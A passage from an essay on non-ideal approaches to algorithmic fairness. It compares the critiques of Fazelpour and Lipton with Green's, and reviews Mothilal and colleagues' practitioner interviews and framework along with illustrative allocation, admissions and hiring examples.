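Both critiques draw on Anderson. Fazelpour and Lipton rely on her book about segregation, while Green uses her work on equality and a 2009 paper in which she argues that a theory unable to represent the causes of an injustice cannot help anyone find a remedy. Green's article does not cite the 2020 paper, and that paper does not cite Green, so they appear to have reached similar views independently.

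In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) cites Green's experiment with Yiling Chen and Green's article on human oversight of government algorithms, but not his article on fairness. Lima and colleagues cite both Fazelpour's and Green's critiques.

Green and Fazelpour also both object to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that algorithms let people "precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals". Green argues that the calculation assumes a court can only release or detain defendants. Fazelpour argues that a trade-off inside a model may not correspond to any conflict between values. He describes a healthcare algorithm that used spending to estimate medical need, although spending was an especially unreliable measure of black patients' needs. Using a better measure of need could have made the system both fairer and more accurate. A better measure would not be enough in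 the pretrial case, because Green thinks part of the gap in risk between groups is real.

Green had made a broader version of his argument earlier, with Viljoen, in *Algorithmic Realism* (2020). That paper appeared within days of Fazelpour and Lipton's and also cites Anderson. Green and Viljoen compare computer science with American law before the First World War, when judges deduced decisions from general principles such as freedom of contract. In 1905, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours. The legal realists opposed this method and wanted judges to consider how their rulings affected people. Green and Viljoen want computer scientists to make a similar change, and they criticize researchers who treat reoffending rates as a fixed "constraint".

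Green and Viljoen include one example from practice. One of them, working with a city's ambulance service, was supposed to shorten response times. The obvious project was an algorithm for dispatching ambulances. But this author found that crews were spending much of their time on calls about homelessness, mental illness and addiction, and instead helped set up a unit that connected these callers with social services. The example shows that the approach can change what an institution does, but Green and Viljoen give no figures for response times or the callers' later welfare.

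Selbst and colleagues' 2019 paper on abstraction is another shared source. Green and Viljoen recount its criticism that researchers prefer definitions of fairness they can carry from one setting to another. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the paper when they warn that metrics may encourage "solutionism", the habit of offering a technical fix for a social problem.

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) blame the failures of fair machine learning on "algorithmic idealism", a complaint close to Fazelpour and Lipton's. In their book *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) develop their alternative, which would replace fairness with repair and redress as the basis of algorithmic ethics. Green thinks the 2021 proposal would require giving up predictive parity in favour of other measures, which American antidiscrimination law would generally forbid. Better housing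 or fewer detentions would avoid this legal obstacle because they would not require a court to set different risk thresholds by race.

### Where the two critiques differ

Green commits himself to a particular ideal, the end of domination and oppression, and judges reforms by whether they bring it closer. Fazelpour and Lipton, by contrast, say how people should reason about injustice but not what a just society would look like. In Sahlgren's terms, Green resembles a transitional theorist, with a distant target and a series of smaller reforms leading towards it. Anderson's approach demands an account of what evidence would lead a reformer to revise the ideal. Green doesn't give one, though he acknowledges that people dispute what equality requires.

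Green is also more willing than Fazelpour and Lipton to settle a question with formal methods. If neither the disparity nor the decision involves a social hierarchy, he would proceed with the usual fairness metrics, which they value mainly as a prompt to investigate. A lot therefore depends on who answers Green's opening questions. He notes that supporters of formal methods tend to see no hierarchy even in pretrial detention, and he wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say. Pretrial detention suits his method because the racial hierarchy behind it is well documented. The method offers less help where people disagree about whether a hierarchy exists.

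Fazelpour and Lipton pay more attention to responsibility than Green does. His reforms would need action from legislatures, housing agencies, courts and community groups, but he says much less about what each of them is obliged to do, or what a court should do while the others fail to act.

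## Whether the approach tells practitioners what to do

Fazelpour and Lipton say that a useful method in this field must guide a given agent in a world full of injustice, a capacity philosophers call action guidance. Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, think the 2020 paper falls short of this standard because its guidelines, though promising, are not specific enough to translate into the design of an application. A data scientist who sets out to understand the causes of an injustice, as the paper recommends, still has to work out which data to collect, when to stop looking, and what to change in the model.

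They have a similar complaint about Lundgard's (2020) proposal in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*. Lundgard separates what a principle of justice distributes (the measure) from how it distributes it (the rule). If a principle requires equal accuracy for all groups, accuracy is the measure and equality is the rule. Lundgard argues that fairness researchers tend to choose measures that resemble resources, such as income, and so overlook how differently people can use the same resource. For example, a free bus pass is of little use to a wheelchair user if the buses have no ramps. Following Amartya Sen, Lundgard would measure capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and would put this into practice through a participatory, democratic process.

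Mothilal and colleagues consider this more sophisticated than the 2020 guidelines but doubt that developers could translate what they learn about capabilities into precise changes to a model. They worry that if users and developers understand a system differently, it could remain unfair even after several rounds of feedback. They offer no evidence that this happens, and the same worry applies to almost any design process that relies on user feedback.

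### What practitioners said they do

Between June and August 2023, Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners with technical jobs. The participants built systems for public health, agriculture, finance and other fields. They came from 10 countries, and 14 of them worked in the Global South.

The participants did not neatly follow the three steps that Fazelpour and Lipton describe. Their methods ranged between ideal and non-ideal theorizing. Sixteen concentrated on fairness metrics without questioning whether machine learning suited the problem. One participant had to shrink a model to run on basic mobile phones, which made it less accurate, and planned to build a decent model first and consider its ethics afterwards.

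Twelve practitioners diagnosed what the study calls imperfect conditions, which is closer to non-ideal theory. For example, a researcher working on stress prediction doubted that heart rate, breathing, sleep signals and a few survey questions captured enough of what was happening in the body. But the practitioners mostly didn't document these diagnoses.

Eighteen wanted a more structured way to align values among the people involved in a project. One described an academic adviser who walked out of a presentation about software that predicts students' success. The predictions were accurate, but the adviser thought the resulting advice was wrong for students.

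Many of the obstacles were institutional. Eight participants had worked on government projects where they received the data on secure servers and knew little about how it was collected. Seventeen said their bosses were unavailable to hear about technical choices that could affect fairness. A data scientist at a consultancy said of their team, "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it."

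Interviews like these can show which obstacles practitioners notice and how they explain their choices, but self-reports are not evidence of what practitioners actually do. The interviews also cannot show how common the obstacles are, because the researchers selected people for their relevant experience (purposive sampling) and found some of them through other participants (snowball sampling). They turned away people who wanted to work on responsible machine learning but were not yet doing so, which may have made the group more conscientious than most.

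The researchers used concepts from ideal and non-ideal theory to analyse the transcripts, so a participant's position on the spectrum is the researchers' interpretation. They also did not ask anyone to try the 2020 guidelines. The interviews are therefore better evidence that practitioners need help than that Fazelpour and Lipton's advice fails to provide it.

### A framework for recording choices

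Mothilal and colleagues propose a framework in which practitioners record five kinds of component and the links between them. One participant's project shows how it could work. A government client wanted models for the "equitable" distribution of a state resource but did not define the word. The team considered timely delivery, geography and the representation of different communities, but the location data were inaccurate and information about communities was missing. After informal discussions, the team looked for an interpretation of equity whose data problems it could feasibly fix.

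The study does not apply the framework to this project. In the table, the realized goal, intervention and assumption are invented.

| Component | What practitioners record | Allocation project |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract value | The ideal they want to serve | Equity |
| Realized goal | A concrete result they think expresses the ideal | The same number of deliveries per household in every district |
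| Undesirable property | A specific fault in the data | Inaccurate locations; missing information about communities |
| Intervention | An action that addresses the fault | Resurvey a sample of locations |
| Known assumption | What they take for granted when they act | Errors in the sample are typical of the rest |

In the first of four phases, the team diagnoses the faults in its data. In the second, it links each fault to the goals it threatens, and each goal to a value. Here, inaccurate locations threaten timely delivery and a fair geographical spread, while the missing information threatens the representation of communities. In the third phase, the team links its interventions to the faults they address and to the assumptions behind them. It would find that the new survey improves the location data but that nothing addresses the missing information. In the last phase, the team repeats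 the process and records what changed and why.

Suppose the team settles for a geographic interpretation of equity. Two districts have 500 households each, and each district receives 250 deliveries, so the team meets its goal. But in one district, only 10 of the 100 households in a minority community receive anything, compared with 240 of the other 400. A manager could learn from the team's record that nobody had checked for this disparity, but not whether geography alone is enough for equity. And if teams choose the interpretation whose data is easiest to fix, they will tend to favour communities that the government already records well.

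The framework also narrows what counts as a diagnosis. Anderson's doctor starts with a patient's complaint, whereas Mothilal and colleagues start with the properties of a dataset. If the minority community lacks supplies because a local official diverts them, the cause may not correspond to any fault in the data. Mothilal and colleagues regard diagnosis as a first step towards asking whether machine learning suits a problem. Sixteen of their participants had skipped that question, yet none of the framework's four phases directly includes it. They also acknowledge that they have not worked out how practitioners should present such a large map to others.

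The 2024 paper proposes the framework without testing it. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) does not test it either, but is relevant to one of its components. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly in the Global North, about how they identify and handle assumptions. They found confusion about what assumptions are and what to do with them, and practitioners often recorded assumptions vaguely. Two teams with the same data could therefore list quite different "known assumptions".

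### Whether metrics guide any better

Fazelpour and Lipton object that fairness metrics also leave open what the current decision-maker should do about a disparity. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks metrics already provide complete guidance, but it doesn't make the non-ideal approach more specific.

In *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, Sahlgren (2023) draws on philosophical debates about action guidance to ask when fairness metrics can produce definite verdicts and usable instructions. In those debates, a principle guides action only if it gives clear and consistent verdicts on a stated range of cases and the person applying it has the information and ability to do so. An "action-guidance gap" occurs when a responsible person cannot use a framework to act on its principles.

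Metrics meet some of these conditions well. Two analysts who calculate equalized odds from the same data will get the same answer. In the invented court, once the replacement tool is in use for group B, both would report a gap of 15 percentage points in false-positive rates. But they could still disagree about whether a gap of that size is acceptable, or whether the court should care more about predictive parity. The court could address this in advance by setting a maximum gap and ranking the metrics by priority, or by agreeing to consult the people affected.

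Applying the approach would still require the right data. Privacy law or internal policy may prevent analysts from seeing a person's race, and a court that detains someone never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

Clearer instructions are not necessarily better. The admissions algorithm in the 2020 paper had an exact target, and meeting it left women with fewer places in machine learning. A principle can also be useful without giving exact instructions, because an institution can use even a distant target to decide which way to move. So the vagueness of the non-ideal approach is not evidence that it is wrong. But the approach is demanding to use, because practitioners need to know what caused a disparity and what a remedy would do. The eight participants who received government data on secure servers often did not know how the data had been produced.

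### What to investigate

The objection is weakest on what to investigate. A practitioner who follows Fazelpour and Lipton will ask what produced a disparity, which other institutions contributed to it, and how people will respond to a remedy. In the allocation project, this would mean asking why government records omit some communities. A team could calculate a metric or complete the map of data faults without asking that question.

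In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks make this advice more specific. They argue that people should morally evaluate the whole trajectory of change that an intervention sets in motion, including how quickly benefits arrive, what injustices people suffer in the meantime, and whether the plan would still work if conditions turned out somewhat differently (its robustness). They also want decision-makers to examine what their model of society includes and to seek out people with different perspectives and aims when building it.

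A university department could apply the approach by asking whether its admissions policy would still work if other universities did not cooperate, and by checking the results regularly.

Because social effects are hard to predict, the political theorist Jon Elster would judge a policy mainly by whether the procedure behind it avoids known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice, and accept the results in most cases. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that even a good procedure sometimes produces results that an institution should overrule, and that recognizing those cases requires looking at outcomes. They also admit that simple models of social change are too fragile for fine-tuning a policy in advance, so they emphasize monitoring.

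### Which option to choose

Knowing what to investigate does not settle what to do with the findings. Suppose a department has 100 places a year in machine learning and gives 20 of them to women. A quick plan would raise this to 30 immediately and keep it there. A slower plan, involving work with schools, would leave the number at 20 for five years and then raise it to 45. After eight years, the quick plan would have admitted 240 women and the slow plan 235. After ten years, the totals would be 300 and 325.

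The better plan depends on how far ahead the department looks. Fazelpour and colleagues would not choose by the totals alone, because a department can learn from its early results and change course. They also ask what each generation is entitled to, since the applicants who lose out during the first five years are not the ones who benefit later. They offer no general solution to these trade-offs.

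They also leave a harder case unresolved. An employer in a highly racist society is filling a customer service job, and the best-qualified applicant belongs to an underrepresented minority. Customers' racism could damage this applicant's performance reviews and make them more likely to leave. An algorithm that accounts for this may rank a less qualified applicant higher, which would mean acquiescing to the racism, while one that ignores it will predict the likely outcome poorly. The case shows why a metric applied to a single decision is inadequate, but the employer still has to decide whom to hire.

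Green says the lack of a precise roadmap is a strength of his own method, because what reformers can achieve depends on local actors, policies and ideologies. He suggests a procedure from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright for narrowing the options. Reformers list policies that would be desirable, keep those likely to work in practice, and look for ones that could win enough support. In the pretrial case, affordable housing and an end to detention for minor charges might both pass the first two tests, while only the change to detention has enough political support.

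This is a reasonable defence for a reform movement, which can pursue several policies and wait for opportunities. It is less helpful to a team that has to deliver one model by a deadline. One team lead told Mothilal and colleagues that "the government won't wait for long". Green's argument also shows only that no single plan suits every circumstance, which does not rule out a detailed guide to one decision in one place, such as pretrial release in a particular state.

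Fazelpour and Lipton reply that such choices require human judgement. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Proceed with Caution*, but for a different reason. Procedural justice requires treating relevantly similar cases alike, and they argue that under structural injustice, algorithms alone cannot represent in enough detail which cases are relevantly similar. They conclude that only human deliberation can resolve this problem.

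If they are right, no formula will make these decisions for practitioners, but practitioners can still receive guidance. Doctors, for example, exercise judgement and also learn from case histories that follow a patient from symptoms to treatment. The 2020 paper contains no comparable case, and Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed's objection is largely correct on the question of which option to choose.

### Who must act

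Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, give engineers a more definite answer about responsibility than Fazelpour and Lipton do. They argue that engineers are responsible for predictive justice, a standard for the model itself, and should be wary of trying to engineer a just society through technology. On this view, a developer should correct a model's unequal accuracy but has no special duty to reform the schools. Lazar and Stone therefore reject both the view that engineers should concentrate on a model's performance and leave its social costs to policy-makers, and the opposite view that the task is to build just societies and not just algorithms.

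An institution's responsibility can be harder to determine because the effects of its policy depend on what others do. Fazelpour and colleagues return to the partial compliance study that Fazelpour and Lipton wrote with Dai. In its simulation, only some employers follow a parity policy, and applicants choose where to apply based on how many people from their group each kind of employer hires. Disadvantaged applicants tend to apply to the employers that follow the policy, and advantaged applicants to the others. The invented numbers below illustrate a possible result.

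| | Employer with a parity policy | Employer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged applicants hired | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Advantaged applicants hired | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |

Both employers hire 20% of applicants from each group, so both satisfy statistical parity. Yet the first hires four times as many disadvantaged applicants as the second, and the two workforces are now largely segregated. An auditor who looked only at parity could not tell which employer was making an effort. The simulation helps explain why one employer's metric is a poor guide to its responsibility, but it does not show how much more the first employer should do when the second does nothing.

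In the interviews, responsibility often fell to whoever was building the model. The participant with the "equitable" allocation project also worked on software for deciding which places most needed roads. Four or five people marked out the areas on satellite images. If they left out an area, the participant said, they had no way of knowing whether people there needed a road. Drawing the boundary both improved a prediction and made public policy, so Lazar and Stone's division of labour would not settle which of the two these developers were doing. Fazelpour and Lipton's questions would at least have given them a reason to ask the government who should draw it.
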